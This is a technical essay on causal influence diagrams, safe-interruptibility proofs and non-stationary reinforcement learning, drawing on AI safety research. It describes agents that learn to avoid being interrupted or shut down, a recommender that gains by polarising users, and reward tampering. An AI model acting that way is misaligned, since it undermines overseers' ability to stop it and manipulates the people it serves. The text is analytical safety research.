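# Causal incentive analysis and convergence proofs when the environment changes

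## Stationarity, and how to read a causal influence diagram

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical signal called the reward. Two kinds of theory help predict what such agents will do. Convergence proofs describe an agent's behaviour after unlimited learning, usually in an environment whose rules stay fixed. Causal influence diagrams show which things affect which, and an analyst can use them to work out whether an agent could gain by controlling, tampering with or influencing something, such as the opinions of the people it serves. The rules rarely stay fixed outside the laboratory, so it matters whether conclusions drawn from the diagrams depend on fixed rules as much as convergence proofs do.

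*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses a recommender, an algorithm that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Posts can change the user's opinions, and a more emotional user may click more predictably, so the recommender could gain by polarising people. The paper proposes training a separate model of the user's preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks that model predicts, rather than for the user's actual clicks. The proof relies only on the fact that changed opinions then no longer affect the reward, so it needs no figures for how persuadable people are. But suppose that, a year later, tastes have shifted, an election has taken place, and the recommendations themselves have changed the users. Whether the proof still holds depends on which of these changes affect it, and on whether it assumed that none would occur.

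### Markov decision processes

Most theory in reinforcement learning describes the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step t the environment is in a state Sₜ and the agent takes an action Aₜ. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or in some versions to each state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's task is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards discounted. In a simple model of the recommender, the state is the user's current opinion, the action is a post and the reward is a click.

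The definition contains two separate assumptions about time. The Markov property holds if the present state and action make the rest of the past irrelevant to predicting the next state. Stationarity holds if the transition probabilities do not depend on the time step, so that Pₜ(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a) for every t, where Pₜ denotes the probabilities at step t. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), storing a Markov process takes one table of transition probabilities for each step if the process is not stationary, but only one table in total if it is.

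A process can be stationary even when random outside events affect it. The same work describes an office robot in a building where mail arrives with probability 0.2 at any step, whatever the robot does. The modeller includes the arrivals in the transition probabilities, and the process remains stationary. It would no longer be stationary if the probability rose to 0.6 in December. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) defines the general case by giving the transition and reward functions a time index, pₜ and rₜ. The best policy then needs a time index too, since the best action in a given state can differ between March and December.

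Safety papers that use MDPs usually take stationarity for granted. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) is unusual in stating it, as one of its "implicit assumptions", alongside discrete time steps, freely chosen actions and the Markov property. The paper defends the assumption by appealing to what the state contains. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be the position of dirt and obstacles in the house. For an agent acting in the wider world, the paper suggests using the state of the entire universe, as physics describes it. Physicists usually assume that the same laws hold at all times, so the transition function is stationary. This argument works for the universe but not for the vacuum cleaner's state. While builders renovate the bathroom, dust settles faster than it did last month, and the positions of dirt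 and obstacles don't explain the difference. As a footnote in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* remarks, calling a model stationary amounts to claiming that its state includes enough detail to make the time step irrelevant.

### Adding time or the universe to the state

It follows that one can make any process stationary by putting whatever is missing into the state. The simplest missing item is the clock. Take a process with transition probabilities Pₜ that vary from step to step, and define a larger state (s, t). Then

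T̂((s′, t+1) | (s, t), a) = Pₜ(s′ | s, a),

and transitions to any other time have probability zero. T̂ is one fixed function, so the enlarged process satisfies the definition of stationarity. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, state this as a duality: any MDP whose transitions or rewards vary with time is equivalent to a stationary process in which part of the state, the time variable, is hidden from the agent. They regard the two descriptions as complementary views of one problem, and note that the hidden-state view makes convergence analysis easier to formalise.

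The equivalence is exact, but it is almost no use to a learner. A basic way to learn transition probabilities is to count. The estimate of T(s′ | s, a) is the number of times action a in state s led to s′, divided by the number of times the agent tried a in s. Suppose a recommender serves one user one post a day for a year, with five possible opinions and three kinds of post. There are 15 pairs of opinion and post, so it gets an average of about 24 observations per pair. Once the date is part of the state, there are 5,475 pairs. The recommender meets 365 of them once each and never meets them again. Lecarpentier and Rachelson write that "no exploration is allowed along the temporal axis". They add that this difficulty disappears in episodic tasks, where the agent can restart the same process many times. A company whose users sign up on different dates can gather plenty of evidence about the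 thirtieth day after sign-up, but it can observe 15 March 2026 only once.

Adding time to the state also takes more memory, though this is a milder drawback. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares time-augmented states with keeping the old states and indexing the values and policies by time. The two give identical values, and in both the tables grow in proportion to the number of steps.

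A learner can avoid the counting problem if the environment is similar on neighbouring dates, because yesterday's data then help predict today, but this similarity is an additional assumption. Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume a bounded rate of change, so that the transition probabilities at times t and t′ differ by at most a constant times |t − t′|. Another common assumption is piecewise stationarity, in which the rules stay fixed for a period and then change abruptly. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that with no such assumption, the agent has no consistent signal to learn from.

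Treating the whole universe as the state runs into the same problem on a larger scale. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, considers an agent whose state is its complete history of observations, rewards and actions. No history ever repeats, because each is longer than the last, which rules out any method that counts visits. Hutter therefore maps histories onto a small set of summary states. He proves that a stationary MDP over those summaries can solve the original problem even where the summarised process is neither Markov nor stationary, provided the summaries suffice to represent the solution. This supports the optimist, since a learner may be able to use a stationary model of a changing world. But this defence relies on the summaries being sufficient, where the other relied on physical law, and nobody can check that sufficiency by appeal to physics.

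An agent inside the universe also cannot hold the universe's state in memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model the agent as a program running inside a larger computation whose rules are fixed. They prove that such an agent faces a partially observable process with infinitely many states, whatever its capacity. In their setting, an agent that stops learning does worse than one that keeps adapting. The objective there is a measure of continual adaptation that they devised, so the result does not carry over directly to agents that maximise an ordinary reward. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) starts from a similar premise, that the world appears complex and non-stationary to an agent of bounded capacity.

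The appeal to physics therefore supports arguments about what would be optimal given the true dynamics, but not arguments about what an agent will learn. An analyst may put anything in the state only when nothing has to be estimated.

### Four kinds of change

"The environment changes" covers several situations that matter differently to an incentive argument. The recommender can meet all four of these.

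| Kind of change | Example | What varies in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside drift | An approaching election makes political posts more persuasive | Transition probabilities vary with the date, whatever the recommender did |
| Agent-caused drift | Months of angry posts leave users quicker to take offence | Transition probabilities vary with the recommender's earlier actions |
| Changing objective | The company stops rewarding clicks and starts rewarding reading time | The reward function |
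| Structural change | Engineers begin to retrain the click model on users whom the recommender has already influenced | A causal link appears: influenced opinions now affect predicted clicks |

Khetarpal and colleagues classify non-stationary problems by scope (which components change) and by driver (whether the agent contributes to the change). The driver is "passive" when the drift comes from outside, "active" when the agent causes it, and "hybrid" when both happen. A changing objective is a matter of scope and can have either driver, since the company may revise the reward or the agent may tamper with it. Their scheme does not single out structural change, which is the difficult case for diagrams.

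Whether a change counts as agent-caused drift depends on what the state includes. If the state includes the user's opinion, a post that hardens the opinion causes an ordinary transition in a stationary MDP, not drift. If the state omits the opinion, the same event appears as a click probability that changes with past posts. Strictly speaking, the Markov property then fails too, because the current state doesn't record everything from the past that affects what happens next.

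People and other learning systems are a common source of nonstationarity. Khetarpal and colleagues show that an agent can treat others with fixed policies as part of the environment, by averaging the transition probabilities over the actions those others would take. The resulting single-agent problem is stationary until the others learn, which changes the averages. A recommender's users learn in this way, partly from the recommender itself.

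How fast the environment changes and how much of the change is visible also matter, mostly to learners. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents whose parameters stay fixed after training and which adapt only through the record of recent experience in their input. It considers what changes, how the change unfolds (abruptly, gradually or in recurring phases), and how much of it the agent can observe. In a stationary task, more experience usually provides more evidence. After a change, old experience can mislead the agent, but it can become useful again if the old conditions return.

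### The parts of a diagram

In a causal influence diagram, nodes stand for variables and are connected by arrows. No sequence of arrows may lead from a node back to itself. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices. Diamond utility nodes stand for what the agent maximises, and no arrows leave them. Round nodes stand for everything else; *Agent Incentives* calls them structure nodes and the reward-tampering paper calls them chance nodes.

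The smallest diagram of the recommender before the repair has one node of each type: posts (decision), opinion (chance) and clicks (utility). Posts affect the opinion, and both affect clicks, so the arrows are posts → opinion, posts → clicks and opinion → clicks.

An arrow into a chance or utility node represents a causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which many authors draw dotted. It means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before choosing. The fuller version in *Agent Incentives* separates the user's original opinions from the influenced opinions that result from reading the posts. It also adds a model of the user's opinions, which depends on the original opinions and has an information link to the posts, so the recommender observes the model but not the opinions themselves.

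A directed path is a sequence of arrows that all point the same way. If no directed path leads from X to Y, changing X cannot change Y. If one does, changing X might change Y, but need not. Everitt and colleagues therefore use a diagram alone only to show that an agent has no reason to influence something, never to show that it has one. In the original recommender, a path runs from posts through influenced opinions to clicks. The repaired design removes that path by making the utility node predicted clicks, which has no arrow from the influenced opinions.

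### From a diagram to numbers

The arrows do not show how large each influence is. To get a numerical model, we give each chance and utility node a function that computes its value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and a background noise variable, and we give the noise a probability distribution. These functions and distributions together are called a parameterization, and one diagram is compatible with infinitely many of them. The decision node has no function until the agent chooses a policy.

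Invented numbers for the three-node recommender show how much two parameterizations can differ. Suppose an apolitical post leaves the user's opinion mild and draws a click with probability 0.5, whatever the opinion. A political post turns the opinion strong with probability p. Users with strong opinions click on the political post with probability 0.9, users with mild ones with probability 0.4. A political post then yields expected clicks of

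0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p,

which exceeds 0.5 as soon as p is above 0.2. At p = 0.1 the recommender does best with apolitical posts, 0.5 against 0.45. At p = 0.4 it does best with political posts, 0.6 against 0.5, and it owes the advantage entirely to changed opinions, because users whose opinions stay mild click on political posts less often than on apolitical ones. The arrows are the same in both cases.

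Everitt and colleagues define four incentive concepts (value of information, value of control, response incentives and instrumental control incentives) for numerical models of this kind. They say a diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one compatible parameterization has it.

The noise variables in a parameterization must be mutually independent. The unmodelled random factors that affect a user's opinion must therefore carry no information about those that affect the clicks. A political scandal left out of the diagram violates this if it hardens opinions and also keeps people at their screens. Drawing the scandal as its own node, with arrows to both opinion and clicks, fixes the problem.

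The restriction affects how a diagram can represent a changing environment. Neither paper spells this out, but it follows from the definition. If the probabilities follow a timetable fixed in advance, the noise can remain independent, because the timetable is not random. If an unpredictable switch alters several variables or time steps together, they share a random cause, and the diagram needs a node for the current regime.

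### D-separation

Arrows also determine which variables can carry information about which others. The rule for this is d-separation, which determines whether a set Z of variables with known values blocks a path between two variables. A path can follow arrows in either direction. There are three patterns to check along it, and the fuller recommender diagram contains them all.

- Chain: original opinions → model → posts. Knowing the model blocks the path. Once one knows what the model contains, the choice of posts reveals nothing further about the user's original opinions along this route.
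- Fork: model ← original opinions → influenced opinions. The model and the influenced opinions are correlated because they share a cause, and knowing the original opinions blocks the path.
- Collider: original opinions → influenced opinions ← posts. This path is blocked as long as nobody knows the middle variable or anything downstream of it. Suppose one learns that a user now holds strong opinions. If the posts were mild, the user probably held such opinions to begin with, so the posts have become informative about the original opinions. Learning only about the clicks, which lie downstream, has the same effect to a weaker degree.

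Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them, and they are then independent given Z under every parameterization of the diagram. In the fork example, a second path runs from the model through the posts to the influenced opinions, so Z must include the posts as well as the original opinions to d-separate the model from the influenced opinions. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so changing p from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't affect any d-separation.

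### Unrolling a diagram over time

Opinions affect which posts the recommender shows next month, and those posts affect opinions. A diagram with one node for opinions and one for posts would contain a loop. Analysts avoid this by unrolling the diagram, giving each time step its own copy of every variable. Everitt and colleagues draw a three-step MDP with states S₁, S₂ and S₃, actions A₁ and A₂, and a reward for each state. Arrows run from S₁ and A₁ to S₂, and from S₂ and A₂ to S₃. The agent chooses a separate policy for each step, which matters because a single policy for all steps would generally be suboptimal in a non-stationary environment.

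Their numerical model uses the same transition function T for both transitions, but the diagram doesn't require this. The definition of a parameterization in *Agent Incentives* gives each node, including S₂ and S₃, its own function and its own noise, and no two nodes have to match. Stationarity is the extra condition that S₂ and S₃ have the same function and the same noise distribution. It follows, though neither paper states this, that any result that holds for every parameterization of an unrolled diagram also holds when the probabilities differ from one time step to the next. In the invented example, p could be 0.1 in January and 0.4 in the month before an election. The diagram would be the same in both months, although a recommender that maximised each month's clicks would switch to political posts.

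Other diagrams do include the assumption of stationarity. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* draws a stationary chain with only two stages, using one transition to represent all of them. This abbreviation is valid only when every transition follows the same probabilities.

An unrolled diagram must therefore represent the four kinds of change differently. Outside drift requires no redrawing if it follows a fixed timetable, but requires a regime node if it is unpredictable. A changing objective requires either a separate reward function at each step or a node for the current reward parameters, as in the reward-tampering paper. Agent-caused drift requires additional arrows. For example, if A₁ alters how users will respond to A₂, and S₂ does not record the alteration, the diagram needs an arrow from A₁ to S₃. Without that arrow the diagram is wrong, and a conclusion that relies on the absence of a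 path may also be wrong.

If the causal structure changes on a known date, the analyst can handle it by drawing the new arrow only in the later copies. When the date is unknown, or depends on what the agent does, one diagram has to cover several causal structures, and Everitt and colleagues concede that causal diagrams "struggle to express dynamically changing causal relationships". The repaired recommender is vulnerable to this problem. In the month when engineers begin to retrain its click model on users it has already influenced, a path opens from its earlier posts, through those users' opinions, to its reward.

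## What convergence proofs assume about the world

Convergence proofs also support safety claims, and a well-known one concerns the off switch. A person supervising a robot sometimes has to stop it. If being stopped reduces the robot's reward, the robot may learn to avoid situations in which people stop it, or to disable the button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot therefore gets the reward for going outside only about half the time, which gives it a reason to stay in and sort, even though its designers cared more about the boxes outside.

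Earlier proposals compensated the agent for each interruption, an idea that also led to agents indifferent to future changes in their objectives. Orseau and Armstrong instead proved that some ordinary learning algorithms lose the bias that interruptions cause in the long run. They note that one could also train an agent to the optimal policy before adding the interruption button. They say the difficulty arises when the agent is "constantly learning and adapting to a changing environment", but their proofs for the standard algorithms assume an environment that does not change.

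### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function I gives the probability that the current situation calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed the button. The interruption policy π^INT is what the agent does when interrupted, such as stepping back from a cliff. The numbers θₜ, between 0 and 1, limit how reliably the agent gives way. If π is the agent's ordinary policy, its actual behaviour at step t is the mixture

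INT^θ(π) = θₜ I · π^INT + (1 − θₜ I) · π.

The limit θₜ is part of the agent, so the button sometimes fails when θₜ is below 1. Orseau and Armstrong accept this because an agent that always stops at the same point may never learn what lies beyond it. They require θₜ to rise towards 1 slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring. One of their schedules sets θ = 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c′ is a constant of at most 1. Another sets θₜ = 1 − c′/log t. With c′ = 1, the first schedule reaches 0.9 after 100 visits to a state. The second takes about 22,000 steps to reach 0.9 and about 485 million to reach 0.95.

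A safely interruptible agent ends up acting as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. The definition starts from a history that the interrupted agent has produced and compares following the optimal policy from there with following the agent's ordinary policy π, both without further interruptions. π is strongly asymptotically optimal if the difference in expected reward tends to zero, and weakly so if only the running average of the difference does. The policy is safely interruptible, in the strong or the weak sense, if for every I and every π^INT there is some sequence θₜ rising to 1 under which π is asymptotically optimal in that sense.

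An agent that maximises reward while taking the interruptions into account can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5, so each reward counts half as much as one a step earlier. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to the second state for a reward of 1. There it can collect another 1, unless an interruption forces it into an action that gives no reward. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. Once θ reaches 0.5, moving is worth less than 1.75, so the agent that plans for interruptions never enters the second state, where it could be interrupted.

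### Q-learning, Sarsa and general environments

Q-learning keeps a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the discounted reward that follows from action a in state s. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it updates the entry by

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the step size, γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the agent actually takes next.

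This difference determines whether the algorithm is safely interruptible. An interruption can force the agent's next action, but it does not change which action has the highest value in the table. Q-learning therefore converges to the values of the uninterrupted task, and Orseau and Armstrong prove it safely interruptible in the strong sense. Sarsa converges to the values of the interrupted policy, and in the two-state example it learns to stay put. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing the next action in the update from the ordinary policy, even when the agent has just obeyed an interruption. The same distinction matters whenever something else overrides an agent's actions.

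Both algorithms need strong assumptions about the environment, so Orseau and Armstrong also consider a much larger class, every deterministic environment that a computer program could generate. Their agent acts optimally for the first program in a list of all such programs that fits its history. Occasionally, it explores at random for log t consecutive steps. With θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense.

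This theorem doesn't require stationarity, because a program can contain any timetable of changes. When a change contradicts the program the agent currently believes, the agent moves down the list. It can never move past the true program, so it revises its belief only finitely often. The program that generates the whole history, including the changes, does have to stay fixed.

The guarantee is correspondingly weak. No computer could run the agent, the class excludes random environments, and the theorem does not limit how long the agent may follow a wrong program. The definition also compares continuations from the same history, so a robot that drives off a quay in its first week is afterwards judged against the best policy available from the bottom of the harbour.

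### Where the Q-learning proof uses stationarity

The result for Q-learning relies on an older theorem by Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), who proved in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* that the table converges to the optimal values Q\* with probability one. Their conditions and those that Orseau and Armstrong add depend on a fixed environment to different degrees.

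- There are finitely many states and actions. This rules out adding the date to the state, which would give a process that runs forever infinitely many states.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An agent could do this in a changing world, but repeated tries average out the noise only if they sample the same distribution. Orseau and Armstrong secure the condition by assuming that every state can be reached from every other, which is no longer true once someone locks a door for good.
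- The step sizes for each state and action have an infinite sum. Estimates can then move any distance, however wrong they are at the start. The steps remaining after any given date also have an infinite sum, so the learner can recover from a change, provided that no further changes follow.
- The squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. This makes the effect of noise die out, but it also forces the step sizes towards zero. The learner thus responds ever more slowly to anything new.
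- One transition function and one reward function apply throughout. The theorem does not number this among its conditions. It enters through the notation, since the transition probabilities that define Q\* have no time index.

The proof depends most directly on the last condition. Jaakkola and colleagues subtract Q\* from both sides of the update and show that the remaining error tends to shrink. If the optimal values change over time, one can split the new error into two parts:

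Qₜ₊₁ − Q\*ₜ₊₁ = (Qₜ₊₁ − Q\*ₜ) + (Q\*ₜ − Q\*ₜ₊₁).

Learning reduces the first part. The second part is the movement of the target, which the step size does not affect. *Tracking Drift* (2026) bounds this movement for a variant of Q-learning that adds a bonus for random behaviour. The optimal values move by at most (Δr + γ V Δp)/(1 − γ) in one step, where Δr and Δp are the largest changes in reward and in transition probabilities, V is the largest possible value and γ is the discount factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and there is no bonus, then values lie between 0 and 10, and a change of 0.01 in the transition probabilities moves the optimal values by at most 0.9.

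An agent can try an action infinitely often and still try it very rarely. Suppose a state offers two actions, someone presses the button on every visit, and neither the interruption policy nor the agent's current preference selects the second action. Orseau and Armstrong's first schedule, with all constants at 1, uses θ = 1 − 1/√n and an exploration rate of 1/√n. The agent then tries the second action on its nth visit with probability 1/(2n). These probabilities sum to infinity, which satisfies the condition. But the expected number of tries in the first million visits is about seven, and it takes another 6.4 million visits to rise by one. The theorem still holds in a fixed environment despite this delay. If the second action became valuable after the millionth visit, though, the agent would probably not find out for a very long time.

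### A reward that changes once

Shrinking step sizes slow learning after a change, even when the learner estimates only one number. Suppose an action pays a reward with mean 1 for 1,000 steps and mean 0 afterward. With step size 1/n, the estimate is the average of all rewards so far. After 1,000 more steps, its expected value is 1,000/2,000 = 0.5. It falls to 0.1 only when n reaches 10,000, 9,000 steps after the change.

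With a constant step size of 0.1, each new reward removes a tenth of the remaining error. The expected estimate k steps after the change is 0.9ᵏ, which drops below 0.1 at the 22nd step. But the estimate never settles if rewards are noisy. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, it keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of √(0.1/1.9), or about 0.23.

| Step size | Steps after the change until the expected estimate reaches 0.1 | Long-run standard deviation of the estimate |
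|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 9,000 | tends to 0 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.23 |

The sequence 1/n meets both step-size conditions. A constant step size fails the second, since infinitely many copies of 0.01 add up to infinity, so the convergence theorem does not apply to the learner that adapts faster. If the mean switched between 1 and 0 every 1,000 steps forever, the 1/n estimate would still converge, but to 0.5, which is never the correct value. An estimate with a constant step size can stay close to the moving mean.

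Tracking can perform better than any converging algorithm even when the environment is stationary. Sutton, Koop and Silver give a simple example in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* and report the same effect in computer Go.

### Several agents learning at once

Safe interruptibility is harder to achieve when other agents are learning in the same environment. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. So Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake when the road is snowy. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for one agent would not prevent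 this, because each car's environment includes another driver and another learning car.

The original definition depends on the agent becoming optimal, and most algorithms have no such guarantee when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define safe interruptibility by what happens in a single update. Their first condition still requires infinite exploration while θₜ rises to 1. The second requires that interruptions make no difference to the update, once the current tables, the state and the action are given:

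P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

Agents that use an update such as Q-learning's and explore enough meet both conditions if they observe everyone's actions, but not if they see only their own. The proof of the second claim uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions push the first agent towards 0 and the second towards 1. When the first agent plays 0, its chance of a reward depends on how often someone interrupts the second, which the first cannot see, so the interruptions affect the values in its table.

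El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by signaling to every agent when any agent has been interrupted, and deleting the interrupted steps from the data. This works only because their interruptions do not depend on the outcome of the current action. If operators interrupted only after a particular bad outcome, deleting those steps would teach the agent that the outcome never happens.

The condition on single updates also holds when something other than the agents changes the environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues do not state this for changing transition functions, but their proof treats each time step separately, so the transition function may differ over time. The proof needs only that the next state and reward do not depend on θ once the state and joint action are known. Changes that the agents cause can break the condition. If repeated emergency stops wear out a robot's brakes and the state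 does not record the wear, the next state depends on past interruptions.

The theorem about Q-learning therefore contains two separable claims. The first, that interruptions do not bias the update, holds in many changing environments, but the second, that the agent becomes optimal, requires the environment to settle down. The first claim is also weaker as a safety guarantee. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that interruptions can still make agents visit some states more often, which steers them towards one equilibrium rather than another.

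### Small changes around a fixed model

Learning theorists have relaxed the convergence theorem. In *MDPs in Varying Environments* (2002), Szita, Takács and Lőrincz define an ε-MDP. Its transition probabilities may change at every step, but for every state and action they must stay within a total distance ε of one fixed base model. The reward function does not change.

In such an environment Q-learning need not converge, but it ends up near the optimal values of the base model. *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs* gives the eventual error as at most

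2γMε/(1 − γ),

where M is the difference between the largest and smallest optimal values. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the error is at most 18 per cent of that range. The bound becomes empty when ε exceeds (1 − γ)/2γ, because any guess between the smallest and largest values would do as well. That happens at about 0.056 for γ = 0.9, and already at about 0.005 for γ = 0.99. An agent that plans far ahead thus needs a much steadier world before the theorem tells its designers anything.

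Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, also let the rewards vary by up to δ and tolerate a finite number of larger deviations. Their theorem covers the single change of reward in the step-size example. It correctly implies that the 1/n estimate approaches 0, but does not show that this takes thousands of steps. If the mean alternates between 1 and 0 forever, one can take 0.5 as the base and δ = 0.5. When later rewards are ignored (γ = 0), their bound places the estimate within 2 of the base, an interval wider than the range of mean rewards.

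The more general bound is also looser in ordinary cases. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it allows an error of up to 36, although no value can exceed 10. The bound of Szita and colleagues allows an error of at most 1.8 in the same case.

Csáji and Monostori also show that a learner's estimate can end up far from its targets even when every update moves it closer to the current one. They alternate two update rules, with targets at 1 and −1. Each update reduces the distance to its target by a tenth, but overshoots to the far side. Starting from 0, the estimate moves to 1.9, then −3.61, then 5.15, and eventually swings between about 19 and −19. With small steps this does not happen, and in their experiments the estimates stay close to the alternating targets.

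Neither theorem covers drift that is slow but never stops. If tastes shift slightly each month, any fixed model of them eventually becomes inaccurate.

### Regret under a budget of change

A second line of work drops the fixed model and limits the total amount of change. It measures performance by regret, the reward an agent misses compared with some standard. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) explains the choice of standard. Static regret compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole period, which makes little sense if the best policy changes. Dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each episode:

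R = Σₙ [J(π\*ₙ, fₙ) − J(πₙ, fₙ)],

where fₙ stands for the dynamics in episode n, πₙ for the agent's policy, π\*ₙ for the best policy under those dynamics, and J for expected performance.

The step-size example becomes a regret problem if we add a second option that always gives a reward of 0.5. A learner that averages all past rewards keeps choosing the first option for about 1,000 steps after that option becomes worthless, and loses about 500 in reward. With a constant step size of 0.1, it switches after seven steps and loses 3.5. But if the first option recovers after the learners have abandoned it, neither learner will detect this unless it tries that option again.

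Algorithms for changing environments therefore discard old data and explore again. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) lists the usual methods: restarting the learner, using only a sliding window of recent data, and favouring actions whose value is uncertain (optimism). *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies restarts in problems with finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length. It measures change by a variation budget, the sum of the changes in rewards and transitions from one episode to the next.

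Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, turn algorithms built for nearly stationary environments into algorithms for changing ones. In most of the settings they treat, the dynamic regret over T steps is of order

min{√(LT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3)},

up to constants and logarithmic factors. L is the number of changes and Δ their total size, and the algorithm needs to know neither in advance. No algorithm can do much better in general. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) proves that for every algorithm there is an episodic environment where regret grows at least as fast as Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3), with further factors for the numbers of states and actions and the length of an episode.

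Dividing by T gives an average regret per step of about (Δ/T)^(1/3), the cube root of the average rate of change. Ignoring constants, a total change of 1 over a million steps gives an average regret of about 0.01, and a total change of 1,000 gives about 0.1. Halving the average regret requires the environment to change eight times more slowly. If the total change grows in proportion to T, the average regret never goes to zero. This is the case for a recommender whose users' tastes shift by the same amount every month. Tracking may still work well for it, but it has no guarantee of approaching the best policy.

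Recent work has extended the bounds without removing this limit. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) covers several processes that keep changing whether or not the agent acts on them. Its regret grows more slowly than T only if the total change does too. The theorem also requires a positive chance of visiting every state and action in every episode, which is a much stronger condition than visiting them infinitely often. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents in evolving environments, states a theorem with the same limit on total change. The work on time-varying control replaces finite tables with a smoothness assumption about the dynamics, but it still limits the total change.

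Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that an agent still needs to re-explore when its data have little noise. Zhang studies bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among A options and there are no states to track. Low noise makes each option easier to estimate, but the agent still has to monitor the options it is not choosing, because they might improve. If the designer supplies budgets for noise and change, Zhang's upper and lower bounds agree up to a logarithmic factor. A single policy aiming to match the best noise-free rate for every possible budget must incur a loss of at least order (T/A)^(1/4). Knowing in advance how much the world will change therefore helps, but in practice nobody supplies that number.

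Re-exploration also conflicts with a button that becomes fully reliable. Orseau and Armstrong do not discuss this, but it follows from their definition. In a state where someone always presses the button, the agent follows its own policy on a share 1 − θₜ of its visits, which tends to zero. To track an action whose value keeps changing, the agent has to retry it at a rate that does not tend to zero. Holding θ at 0.9 leaves a tenth of the visits for learning, but the button then fails one time in ten. The conflict disappears only if the interruption policy tries the action, or if the change also shows up somewhere the agent is free to explore.

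Low dynamic regret also does not show what caused the environment to change. Both terms in the formula contain the same dynamics fₙ, whatever produced them. If the recommender makes its users angrier in January, its February regret is measured against the best policy for angry users. It could therefore have almost no regret every month and still have changed its users a great deal.

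## What the graphical incentive tests prove, and for which dynamics

To find out whether a recommender gains by changing its users, an analyst has to separate the clicks it earns by changing their opinions from the clicks it earns in other ways. Everitt and colleagues provide four definitions for this, each with its own test, that apply to a numerical model with a single decision D and total utility U. The definitions depend on the model's current probabilities, but the tests use only the arrows of the diagram, so their conclusions might still hold after changes that invalidate a convergence proof.

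Besides the recommender, Everitt and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts the grades of its applicants. The decision is the predicted grade and the utility is its accuracy. An applicant's race affects which high school they attended, the school affects their education, and their education affects their grade:

race → high school → education → grade → accuracy ← predicted grade.

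The predictor observes the applicant's high school and gender. By assumption, gender has no effect on grades. The university wants accurate predictions that do not treat applicants differently by race or gender.

### Value of information

Take a variable X that the decision does not affect. Let V\*(X) be the best expected utility the agent can attain if it observes X before deciding, and V\*(no X) the best it can attain otherwise, with its other observations unchanged. X has value of information if

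V\*(X) > V\*(no X).

The test adds an information link from X to the decision, then checks whether the decision and the other observations d-separate X from every utility node downstream of the decision. If they do, X has no value of information under any parameterization; otherwise, it has value of information under at least one.

The high school admits value of information because an open path leads from it through education and grade to accuracy. Gender has no such path, so the predictor can ignore it without losing accuracy. Race affects grades only through the high school, which the predictor already observes, so also observing race would not improve accuracy.

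Everitt and colleagues call an observation that fails this test nonrequisite. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the diagram's minimal reduction, which two of the other tests use. In the university's case, the minimal reduction lacks the link from gender to the predicted grade.

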